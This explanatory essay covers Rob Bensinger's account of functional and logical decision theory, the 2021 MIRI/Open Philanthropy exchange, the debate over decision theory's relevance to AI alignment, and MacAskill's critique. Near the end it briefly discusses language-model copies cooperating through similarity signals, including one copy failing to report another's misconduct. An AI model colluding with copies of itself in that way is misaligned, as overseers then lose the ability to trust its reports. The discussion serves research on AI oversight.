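# Rob Bensinger on functional and logical decision theory

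## What is functional decision theory, and what does Bensinger take it to claim?

Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational, given what the chooser believes and wants. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a proposal in this field from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. An agent who follows FDT asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, counting every place where that procedure runs or where somebody predicts it, rather than which physical act of hers would have the best results. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) announced the theory that March, together with an article by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares published the fullest statement that October, in *Functional Decision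 Theory* (2017).

Rob Bensinger is not an author of either paper. He joined MIRI in 2013 and works in communications. According to MIRI's page *Rob Bensinger*, he helps explain its research and strategy. His 2026 profile on LessWrong, the forum where much of this theory developed, still lists that job and says that what he writes there reflects his own views, not necessarily his employer's.

### Four problems and the older theories

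The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The predictor has since left, and the agent can now take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

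On evidential decision theory (EDT), the rational act is the one on whose performance you would expect the best outcome. An EDT agent therefore treats her own choice as news about what the predictor did:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the first sum when they discuss EDT, but they give the right figure a few pages later.) With these stakes, the predictor only needs to be more than 50.05% accurate for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff.

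According to causal decision theory (CDT), the rational act is the one with the best expected causal consequences, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. Any competent predictor can predict this, so the CDT agent usually gets $1,000.

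EDT does not always win, because an EDT agent counts every correlation, including those that give her no influence over anything she cares about. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case called XOR blackmail. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these is true: the house is clean and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is correlated with a clean house and a loss of $1,000, while refusing is correlated with termites and a loss of $1,000,000, so the EDT agent pays. But her payment has no effect on whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is one half, an agent disposed to pay such letters loses $500,500 on average, compared with $500,000 for an agent disposed to refuse them.

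The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces Newcomb's predictor with a copy of the agent. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, know that they reason in the same way, and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because her choice can't affect her twin's, and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. Two EDT agents cooperate, because each treats her own cooperation as evidence that her twin will cooperate too. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

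Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) poses a harder problem for both theories. Omega, an honest being who can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. On tails he asks the agent for $100. On heads he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. He will never come back. Before the toss, a disposition to pay had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a disposition to refuse had an expected value of $0. But now that the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying just costs her $100, so CDT and EDT agents both refuse. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *updateless decision theory* treats this as a case of dynamic inconsistency, since either agent would have seen the value of agreeing if Omega had asked before the toss.

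The remedy in that entry's title goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the policy that looks best from her prior, before she observes anything, and sticks to it. She pays because she never drops the heads branch from her calculation.

### The rule

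Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a third way of filling in one blank in the ordinary formula for expected utility. Everyone in the debate agrees that a rational agent imagines each option in turn and picks the one with the highest expected value. They disagree about what else to change in the imagined world when the option changes. Slightly simplified, the three rules are to choose the option a that maximises:

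```
EDT:   E( V | OBS = x, ACT = a )
CDT:   E( V | OBS = x, do(ACT = a) )
FDT:   E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) )
```

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome, supposing that what follows the bar is true. The operator "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting one variable, recomputing the variables that depend on it, and leaving everything else unchanged. A CDT agent applies it to her physical act, while an FDT agent applies it to a variable that stands for the output of her decision function, given her beliefs P, a graph G of what depends on what, and her observations x. Her physical act depends on that variable, and so does any accurate prediction of the act.

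G has to capture the relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function and their displays depend on its output, though neither calculator causes the other's result. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. Mere correlation doesn't count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

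In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect run the agent's decision function. Setting the function's output to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "two boxes" makes the box 99% likely to be empty. The FDT agent therefore compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box. EDT reaches the same figures by a different method, but the two methods give different answers in the termite case. There, the function's output affects whether the letter comes but not whether there are termites, so the FDT agent refuses to pay. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners run the same function, so the FDT agent compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates.

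Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss counterfactual mugging in the paper, but their rule covers it. In the three lines above, EDT and CDT agents condition on x, what they have seen, so they ignore every world where they would have seen something else. An FDT agent uses x only to pick out *which* output she is setting, here the output for "Omega says tails and asks for $100", so both outcomes of the toss stay in the sum. Setting the output to "pay" yields an expected $4,950 and setting it to "refuse" yields nothing, so she pays.

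Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a close relative of this case, the transparent Newcomb problem. The agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both full. An agent who conditions on seeing a full box compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both. An FDT agent who sees the same full box still takes into account the possibility of an empty one. If the FDT agent takes both boxes whenever the second is empty, the expected payoff is $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 when both are full and $11,000 for taking it, so the agent leaves it.

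The printed rule chooses among acts. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer it to choose among policies, but left this out to keep the exposition simple. The difference matters when several copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose one copy wakes in a red room and another in a blue room, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. A copy who chooses an act for her own colour has to guess what the function yields for the other colour. An agent who chooses a policy can settle both at once with "left in red, right in blue".

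The policy version appears in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* on Arbital, an explanatory wiki where Yudkowsky set out his decision theory at length. He calls the wider family logical decision theory. Arbital's *Logical decision theories* defines the family as every method of choosing based on some version of the rule "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm." FDT is one member. Another is timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010 and whose followers, unlike UDT's, refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. According to Arbital, no member is clearly better than the rest in every respect.

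All of them share a difficulty. If a function outputs "cooperate" on some input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336, so asking what would happen if it output "defect" means supposing something impossible. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and one about a computation is a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a good theory of counterpossibles is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They assume that the agent is given a correct graph G, and they say that learning such a graph from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They also point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them. This is some reason to expect a solution, but the lack of one matters for William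 MacAskill's complaint, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), that what FDT recommends is often indeterminate.

### The 2021 exchange

In a group chat that Bensinger published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), participants discussed how much of this apparatus belongs to FDT itself. Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead, both philosophers by training, were from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy ("OP"). They spoke with Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who did research on decision theory at MIRI, and with Ben Pace of LessWrong and Bensinger himself.

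Carlsmith asked for a case where FDT and an updateless version of EDT give different verdicts. Demski replied that the two are different kinds of things, because updateless EDT is a specific theory, whereas FDT is a framework for MIRI-style theories that may or may not be updateless. He said an "updateful" FDT, whose followers act on everything they have learned, is basically TDT.

Bensinger agreed about the framework but disagreed about how much it covers. As he understood the original intention, FDT meant "UDT-ish approaches to decision theory" and did not include TDT. In effect, he was using whether a theory recommends paying the $100 in counterfactual mugging to decide whether it counts as FDT. His FDT is thus narrower than Yudkowsky's logical decision theory, which can include TDT. In the exchange he also refers to the ideas that the 2017 paper was meant to explain as "LW-style decision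 theory", where LW stands for LessWrong.

Carlsmith, by contrast, had been treating FDT as roughly "updateless CDT", on which an agent judges whole policies from a prior, using the tools of causal decision theory. He recalled that FDT agents pay in counterfactual mugging, which suggested that the theory was updateless. He also recalled that it used do-operators on causal graphs, which suggested that it relied on counterfactuals rather than EDT's conditionals.

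Garrabrant answered by describing a cube with three axes. The first is whether the agent thinks of herself as an algorithm or as a physical object. The second is whether she evaluates her options with counterfactuals, as in CDT, or with conditional probabilities, as in EDT. The third is whether she is updateless or updateful. He thought the first axis was the central one for FDT. He said that people on LessWrong find it obvious that "I am an algorithm", while most decision theorists haven't really considered the idea, and he saw the 2017 paper as a not fully formal attempt to get it across. (*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) builds on this remark, supposing that LessWrong writers were never doing decision theory in the usual sense and need another name for their project.) Garrabrant reported a general consensus at MIRI and LessWrong in favor of updatelessness.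 He called the choice between CDT and EDT more controversial, and suspected that the question might stop making sense once an agent correctly identifies with her algorithm.

Bensinger then located FDT on the cube, saying the intent was "yes algorithm, yes updateless, agnostic about counterfactuals-vs-conditionals". In other words, an agent should choose as an algorithm and from her prior, but FDT leaves open how exactly she should suppose that the algorithm's output is different.

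Bensinger's claim about updating is well supported. The 2017 rule never conditions on the observation, as the full box and the tails toss both show, and Arbital's introduction says explicitly that choosing policies makes FDT updateless. Neutrality is harder to find in the paper. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that causal *and functional* decision theorists "insist that conditionals are not counterfactuals". They call FDT a cousin of CDT and attribute EDT's failures to its use of conditionals. The only contrary evidence is a footnote, where they mention that some functional decision theorists hope for an evidential version and explain that nobody yet knows how to define a probability conditional on a false logical sentence. "Updateless CDT" is therefore a correct reading of the paper.

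Bensinger more or less granted this. He wrote that the paper was meant to start closing the gap between mainstream philosophers and MIRI, and so it "brushed a lot of the interesting details under the rug". He said "we" thought a counterfactual version would be easier to explain, and that the paper failed to make clear that conditional versions were welcome too.

The MIRI researchers thought FDT's neutrality between EDT and CDT mattered less than outsiders suppose. Garrabrant thought it was easy to find cases where the two theories recommend different actions to agents who update, such as XOR blackmail, but that for updateless agents you have to "cheat" by giving the agent some odd, non-Bayesian way of forming beliefs. In the termite letter case, for example, an EDT agent who judges policies from her prior expects to lose $500,500 on average if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses, so she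 refuses, just as a CDT agent would. But Garrabrant added that real agents do form beliefs in odd ways, so the distinction remains. He was partly inclined to think that updateless EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner who identifies with her algorithm, but that pretending to be such a reasoner would lead anyone else to catastrophe. Demski pointed to Troll Bridge, a puzzle in which an agent who reasons by proof about her own behaviour decides not to cross a safe bridge. He said EDT fails there and variants of FDT will often succeed.

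Demski disagreed with Bensinger about more than the label. He thought only the algorithm axis was settled, and he divided it by whether an agent sees herself as one physical instance, as all of her instances at once, or as her policy. Someone who takes the second view might cooperate with her twin but still not know what to do in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the predictor responds to what she *would* do on seeing a full box. Carlsmith asked whether judging policies is the same as being updateless. It isn't, and Demski gave counterfactual mugging as a counterexample. An agent who compares policies after learning that the coin fell tails sees that "pay on tails" will certainly cost her $100, so she refuses.

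Demski said it is reasonable to think that updatelessness is "doomed", and that he had thought so himself at times. A UDT agent needs a prior to judge from, but it is unclear which prior she should use, how much of what she knows she should set aside, and whether realistic agents even have a prior rather than a series of half-coherent states of belief. Someone with these doubts can still want to pay Omega the $100 and look for another way to justify it. She would be working in MIRI's style by any ordinary standard, but she would not be working on FDT as Bensinger defines it. I think Demski's usage fits the research better, although Bensinger's fits the paper.

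Even on the settled axis, a difficulty remains. Beckstead asked how similar another agent has to be before you count as controlling her choice too, and how he would estimate the number of votes he brings to his favoured presidential candidate beyond his own. Demski gave an evidential answer. He proposed looking at how strongly other people's decisions correlate with yours, then at how that correlation changes when you set aside some of what you know. He described the second step as ad hoc. For elections he thought it seldom matters, since very few voters reason this way.

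### Why "FDT"?

Bensinger explained his understanding of why UDT-like theories needed the new name "FDT", copying the reasons from an earlier comment thread. "UDT" seemed less likely to catch on and had come to stand for many different things. "UDT 1.1", the label for one particular version, was clearer but cumbersome. A more substantive reason was that somebody had described UDT to him as FDT plus a theory of anthropics, which concerns how to reason from the fact of one's own existence and location. According to that theory, an agent's decisions matter but her subjective expectations make no sense. A separate name for the decision theory lets people assess it without also accepting the anthropics.

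Soares added a reason that Bensinger had left out, which is that Wei Dai does not endorse FDT's focus on counterpossible reasoning with causal-style graphs. As Soares remembered it, Dai was holding out for an approach closer to EDT, in which the agent assigns probabilities to logical facts she is unsure of and conditions on her algorithm's output in the usual way. He recalled that this was also one reason Dai declined to be listed as a co-author. Soares said he had tried to make the paper's formalism general enough to allow for Dai's approach, but admitted that the paper did not emphasize it and that he and Dai disagreed.

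The new name also caused confusion. Bensinger observed that because the paper introduces the idea in CDT's terms, some people began to use "FDT" only for the variants of UDT that resemble CDT, when it was supposed to cover the whole family. He attributed part of the confusion to differences in how people count decision theories. Given ten distinct decision algorithms, someone in MIRI's circle might count about eight decision theories and a philosopher about two. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing for philosophers, so they called FDT "a decision theory".

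## Why does he think decision theory matters for AI alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their developers intend. In *Comment on decision theory* (2018), an AI Alignment Forum post that he first shared on social media in 2017, Bensinger writes that MIRI studies decision theory because counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination are confusing. He takes the confusion as a sign of gaps in our best understanding of good reasoning. He says MIRI's reason is not that it wants future systems to follow FDT and take one box. Nor is it trying to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can reason about roughly as wide a range of things as people can) is "decision-theoretic", whatever that would involve.

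### Flying blind

He starts from the claim that counterfactual reasoning is central to what people mean by AGI, because a system that plans has to work out what would happen if it took each possible action. But the two standard accounts of how to do this, causal and evidential decision theory, disagree about Newcomb's problem, and both lose money in some cases. FDT needs logical counterfactuals, which nobody knows how to define. So developers trying to build a planner can't yet say exactly what its central operation should be.

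With enough trial and error, Bensinger says, people might make a machine that reasons well about probability without understanding probability theory, since evolution "built" humans that way. But they mostly couldn't tell in advance which kinds of design were promising or predict how capable or safe a proposed design would be, and when something broke they couldn't find the root cause. He calls this flying blind. He wants developers to understand their systems well enough to aim at a narrow design target, and he thinks opaque, improvised designs are incompatible with the way people develop secure software.

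His other analogy is with rocketry. An engineer who knows that gravity obeys an inverse square law can calculate, before building a rocket, that it must reach about 11 kilometres per second to escape the Earth without further thrust. The law alone won't get anyone into space, and discovering it looks nothing like building a rocket. Similarly, he says, people implementing an AGI design will have a much easier time if they already know roughly what counterfactuals are and how they work, even though their work won't look like decision theory.

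I find the analogies persuasive as a case for theory in general, but much less so for decision theory. Engineers could use the law of gravitation to calculate numbers for their designs. Bensinger does not describe a design decision that would change if somebody solved counterfactual mugging. He could fairly answer that nobody before Newton could have listed the uses of gravitation either, but developers would then have to take the usefulness of the research largely on trust.

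In 2021 Bensinger described the wider research programme to which this work belongs, which MIRI called highly reliable agent design and is now usually called agent foundations. He said its problems come from taking formal models of agents and putting the agent inside the world it reasons about. The usual models assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and that it and its environment affect each other only through simple, known channels. Newcomb's predictor violates the second assumption because she responds to how the agent thinks, not just to what it does. An AI is in a similar position if its developers can copy it, inspect it and run it in simulation before they deploy it.

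### Which function should the machine maximise?

Bensinger also quotes a more mathematical version of the argument from Soares. Let Q be the set of actions an AI could take next, and let f be a function that scores each action by how good the universe is if the AI takes it. Soares says we can think of the whole AI problem as finding an action in Q with a high score.

There are two difficulties. First, the agent can't simply calculate f. The rules of chess settle whether White can force a win from the opening position, but no player can work it out, and an AI would face questions like this everywhere. It needs a way to assign probabilities to the results of computations it hasn't finished, which is the problem of logical uncertainty. Second, it is hard to choose f, because "if the AI takes that action" can mean more than one thing. Soares thinks decision theory is relevant to this choice.

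In Newcomb's problem, for example, CDT uses an f that holds the contents of the boxes fixed, which ranks two-boxing higher. FDT uses an f that lets the contents vary with the output of the decision function, which ranks one-boxing higher. A machine that perfectly maximises CDT's f takes both boxes and usually finds the opaque one empty. Making it a better optimiser doesn't help, because it has already found the maximum. Even with a correct theory of counterfactuals, somebody would still have to specify which universes are "good" in Soares's definition.

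Yudkowsky has added that decision theory has several fixpoints, meaning ways of deciding that an agent who already uses them would see no reason to change. A CDT agent who could rewrite itself would become what Yudkowsky calls Son-of-CDT, which is odder than an FDT agent. So developers can't count on a system to arrive at the right decision theory just by becoming more competent, just as they can't count on it to arrive at the right values that way.

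### The 2019 restatement

Bensinger returned to the subject in 2019, in a long exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum with Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He said MIRI was fine with correct reasoning arising in an AGI incidentally or implicitly, as long as it did arise, the system ended up safe, and nothing obscured the properties that matter for alignment. He said the main reason for the research was that CDT and EDT prescribe such strange and inconsistent behaviour that people must have misunderstood something basic about decisions, and had never been a fear that somebody would mistake CDT for the truth and build it into a machine.

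This is in slight tension with Yudkowsky's remark. If a system that starts with CDT never fully abandons it, then it does matter which theory developers put in, or allow training to put in. The two positions are compatible, since Bensinger was describing only the main reason, but his supports research into understanding reasoning in general, while Yudkowsky's supports research into how to find out which decision theory a particular system has.

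Garfinkel was sceptical of the main reason. Philosophers who argue about CDT are mostly arguing about what makes a decision rational, and he did not expect the answer to explain how decision-making works. He said that, similarly, we would not learn much about the computer science or cognitive science of decisions from finding out that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. Bensinger's best reply was that when people try to write down an algorithm that satisfies a decision rule, they tend to find out what the rule really prescribes and make progress on related problems such as logical uncertainty. That seems right to me, but it defends the way MIRI does decision theory and gives little support to the debate over rationality that Garfinkel had in mind.

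### Shah's reply and Filan's rejoinder

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, replied under the 2018 post. He said that Bensinger's account made sense and agreed with his own model, but that he was not going to switch to decision theory. He thought he was better suited to machine learning, and he doubted that agent foundations would do much for the first powerful AI systems. Those systems might not look like the good reasoners that MIRI studies, and the problems were hard enough that people might build powerful AI before anyone solved them.

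Shah found it plausible that aligning systems *much* more powerful than humans would take the depth of understanding MIRI wanted, but also plausible that it wouldn't. He expected less powerful systems to come first. He thought working directly on machine-learning techniques would be enough to make those safe, even though they would pose an existential risk, and that people could then use them to help solve agent foundations before building anything stronger. He suspected this was his main disagreement with MIRI.

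A commenter called gsastry asked what it would mean for the research not to "apply", since decision theory seems to be a general way to understand what AI systems will do. Shah replied, with some confidence, that UDT and logical induction (MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements) have little to do with understanding AlphaGo, which had mastered Go, or OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. He thought standard machine-learning thinking explained them better. He said with less confidence that the same would be true of the first powerful AI systems and whatever agent foundations research had produced by then.

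Daniel Filan, who was also working on a doctorate at Berkeley, accepted the first claim but thought it proved little. Causal decision theory, game theory and probability theory contributed a great deal to people's understanding of how to build AlphaZero (AlphaGo's successor) and OpenAI Five. AlphaZero, for example, compares moves by estimating how the game is likely to turn out after each one, which is ordinary expected-value reasoning. Filan thought the real question was whether MIRI's programme could succeed as well as the classical one had and then influence AI as much, probably after a shorter delay.

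Shah said his second claim already covered this. If MIRI's programme succeeded and significantly shaped the first powerful systems, the claim would be false. That would surprise him if powerful AI came soon, and he wasn't sure what to expect if it came late. He added that if nobody can build powerful AI without agent foundations, little is lost by leaving the subject alone for now. The worrying case is that people can build it without that understanding and the result is a catastrophe. He was concentrating on versions of that case in which powerful AI arrives soon. Filan called this sensible. He had mainly objected to what he read as the suggestion that advanced AI won't use UDT because AlphaGo doesn't.

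gsastry then suggested two intuitions that might lie behind MIRI's view. The first was that an ideal reasoner might be like a Carnot engine, the idealised heat engine that sets an upper limit on the efficiency of every real one. Shah was unsure that any such reasoner exists. Even if one did, he thought people were unlikely to identify it, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning before powerful AI arrived by another route. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski later offered a partial answer to the doubt about existence. A logical inductor, he said, provably meets certain standards of rationality, and a large but finite computer could actually run it. He also said that existing concepts of rationality are very far from giving sound advice to agents who are part of the world they reason about, so his answer does nothing for Shah's worry about time.

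The second intuition was that advanced agents might avoid money pumps, and so behave more like ideal agents. In a money pump, somebody exploits an agent's inconsistent preferences by selling it a series of trades that leave it back where it started, but poorer. Shah agreed that advanced agents should have consistent preferences, and that some utility function would probably describe them. But he denied that the function has to be simple, or that the system has to work by computing the expected utility of every action and choosing the highest. If he is right, a theory of ideal choice could correctly describe a system's behaviour without helping its developers much to understand how it works.

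### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Shah was right about how powerful AI would arrive. Developers built today's strongest systems by training large neural networks, without a theory of logical counterfactuals. But Bensinger had conceded in 2018 that trial and error might be enough to build capable AI. He claimed that people who built it this way would struggle to predict, inspect and repair it, and a system's success at its tasks doesn't show whether they struggle with these things.

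*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) bears more directly on that claim. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. As the title indicates, steering doesn't work reliably, which is the kind of problem Bensinger predicted. However, the proposed remedy is to look for geometric features of the model's activity that predict when steering will fail. This is the sort of machine-learning research Shah recommended, and it doesn't use decision theory.

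A defender of Bensinger could reply that today's models are poor evidence about AGI. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues this by noting that nobody would study the hand-written video-game opponents of the 2000s to learn what algorithms run inside a language model. On this view, applying findings from language models to AGI requires a strong and mostly untested assumption about intelligence. But if current systems are no guide to AGI, they also give no reason to expect AGI to be the kind of reasoner MIRI studied. The reply also becomes harder to defend as systems trained like today's models become more general.

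In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy work and public communication ahead of research, because its leaders thought alignment research, by MIRI or anyone else, was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. They thus accepted Shah's point about timing, but did not share his expectation that ordinary machine-learning methods would make the early systems safe.

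Some of the mathematics has since been used in learning algorithms. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies a theory that grew out of agent foundations, in which an agent holds a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. The paper uses Newcomb's problem as an example, on the grounds that neither CDT nor EDT accurately captures its causal structure. This is the kind of influence Filan had in mind, though on experimental agents rather than the systems companies sell.

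In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues released a set of questions for testing language models on Newcomb-like problems. Some test capability and have an agreed answer, while others test attitude and concern cases on which experts disagree. Attitudes differed a good deal between models, and the answers of more capable models tended to favour EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces a capability question about whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she plays the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If she follows EDT, she should. Without the mask, she would take both boxes if she saw that the second was full, and the predictor, knowing this, would leave it empty. With the mask on, she faces the ordinary problem, takes one box, and probably gets the million.

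The steering study also includes one-boxing among its behaviours, but it is a poor guide to a model's decision theory. Its instructions describe the one-boxer as someone who trusts predictive systems and cares about long-term outcomes, and the two-boxer as a sceptic who wants an immediate reward. But a CDT agent takes both boxes even when it trusts the predictor completely. A model that follows these instructions is adopting a personality, so its answers are little evidence of how it understands "if I take one box".

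A model's answers about such cases may also differ from what it would learn to do in them. In the 2021 exchange, Demski considered agents who meet the predictor repeatedly and learn from experience. If the predictor can predict an agent's choice better than the agent herself can, an EDT agent learns to take one box. So does a CDT agent, on some contentious assumptions, because none of her experiments will ever show that her choice doesn't affect the boxes' contents. If the predictor knows no more than the agent does, the EDT agent learns to take both boxes. Although this argument is about idealised learners, it is the closest thing I know of to the advance predictions Bensinger hoped for, because it identifies features of training for developers to watch.

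The practical stakes are clearest when models interact with copies of themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* measures how similar two models are by how often they give the same answers to the Newcomb-like questions (two that choose at random agree about 34% of the time), and reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. It is becoming possible for developers to run the twin prisoner's dilemma. They would welcome cooperation between two copies working on the same project, but not if one copy's job is to report the other's misconduct. Garrabrant remarked in 2021, half joking, that people might prefer to build tools that are not updateless and don't identify with their algorithm. A system's decision theory matters a great deal to a developer in that position, and this is a more direct reason to study the subject than the one Bensinger gave in 2018.

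## Should a decision theory be judged by how well its followers do?

In the examples so far, the main argument for FDT has been that agents who follow it end up better off. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as the most important test of a decision theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill agrees with the spirit of the test, but says that "FDT gets the most utility" can mean several things, none of which makes a good argument for the theory.

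He relies on a distinction from moral philosophy. A criterion of rightness is a claim about what makes an act right or rational, whatever method the agent used to choose it. A decision procedure is the method itself. In chess, checkmate settles who has won, but a player who thought about nothing else would play badly, so good players follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may believe that the right acts are those that produce the most wellbeing, and still do more good by almost never lying than by calculating the effects of each lie.

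MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria for whether an act is right. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to be asking about decision procedures, namely which theory would give an agent the most utility over her lifetime if she ran it. If that is what they mean, he says, FDT is not a rival to the other two. It also isn't clearly the best procedure, because people do better with rough rules of thumb than they would by running any of the three theories, and in a world where followers of FDT are burned at the stake, it would be better to follow something else. If the test is expected utility instead, a CDT theorist will say that two-boxing has the higher expected utility.

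Demski proposed a more precise test, expected value according to the agent's prior for the problem. MacAskill objected with the case of an agent who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. If she went by her prior, he said, she should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replied that the agent uses her prior to rank policies. Suppose she was 60% confident that she would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other 6. "Always avocado" is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, while "whichever I turn out to like" is worth 10, so she chooses hummus. This resolves the sandwich case and gives "most utility" a clear meaning. But a UDT agent chooses by the same standard, so anyone who doubts that agents should keep judging by their priors will doubt the test too.

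MacAskill proposes global CDT, which applies the causal standard to dispositions, rules and kinds of agent as well as to acts. On this view, defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but a cooperator may be the right sort of person to be, because other people can often tell what sort of person you are and treat you accordingly. A supporter of global CDT can therefore recommend many of the dispositions that attract people to FDT without calling the resulting acts rational. But they can recommend a disposition only if it has good effects. If you are playing against a twin who already exists and can't observe you, becoming a cooperator causes only your own cooperation.

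### Garfinkel's version and Bensinger's first replies

Garfinkel developed the objection in November 2019, when Buck Shlegeris took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. A reader had asked why academic experts were sceptical of MIRI's decision theories. Shlegeris guessed that philosophers cared less than he did about which theory would have good results if he built an agent that used it. Garfinkel thought most philosophers weren't asking that question at all. He was sympathetic to CDT, but he wouldn't build an AI that always acted on it, because if CDT is true, the rational thing to build is whatever will have the best effects, and in a world with predictors that is an agent that one-boxes.

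Bensinger thought this was too lenient on both sides. He replied that MIRI's work belongs to an existing school, success-first decision theory, whose members judge theories by how well their followers fare. David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that a disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that rationality should be an asset to the people who have it. Christopher Meacham wrote in 2010 that it counts in a theory's favour if its followers generally end up richer. Bensinger said the FDT paper was poorly placed in this tradition because it was written by AI researchers who knew the philosophical literature less well. He also thought MIRI had strengthened the tradition. CDT does better than EDT in some problems and worse in others, so judging by results had produced no winner before UDT.

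Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, the chapter Bensinger quoted, compares the approach to a drug trial, in which the researcher varies the treatment and controls for everything else. A decision theorist can do this in a thought experiment, but she has to decide what to vary. In James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist offers you $1,000 on Monday and says that he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account last Friday if he predicted that you would refuse. If the experimenter varies only the act, the earlier deposit stays fixed, and accepting leaves people $1,000 richer than refusing would. If she varies the theory people follow, the predictions change too, and those whose theory has them refuse usually get the million. Greene concludes that someone who cares only about causes can endorse one-boxing, and that the real disagreement is about what to vary.

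Greene also answers the case of FDT followers being burned at the stake by setting aside problems in which the rewards depend on which theory an agent uses, rather than on what the agent does or would do. Newcomb's problem is not one of these, because the predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reason. Greene says this also means that the predictor does not reward irrationality as such.

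He defends varying theories by arguing that once we allow for an agent's limited abilities, false beliefs and bad luck, it would be odd if her rationality were a further handicap. The argument is appealing but isn't a proof. According to a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, the collection in which the chapter appeared, most of the contributors hold that rationality applies first to choices, while Greene explores the view that it applies first to dispositions.

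Bensinger also argued that what makes a decision good doesn't depend on whether it happens in a brain or a machine, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. If somebody learned to emulate human brains tomorrow, supporters of CDT could find themselves in real twin prisoner's dilemmas. Garfinkel agreed, but said he was drawing a different distinction, between a claim about what is rational and a process for making decisions, which applies to people and machines alike.

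Bensinger answered that MIRI, too, is mainly looking for a criterion of rightness. He said this was partly why the theory is called "functional" and not "algorithmic", since it concerns an agent's outputs, whatever steps she takes to reach them. MIRI researchers write algorithms to find out what a criterion implies, and so do philosophers. Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, for example, proposed step-by-step ways of deliberating for problems where the usual statement of CDT doesn't settle what to do.

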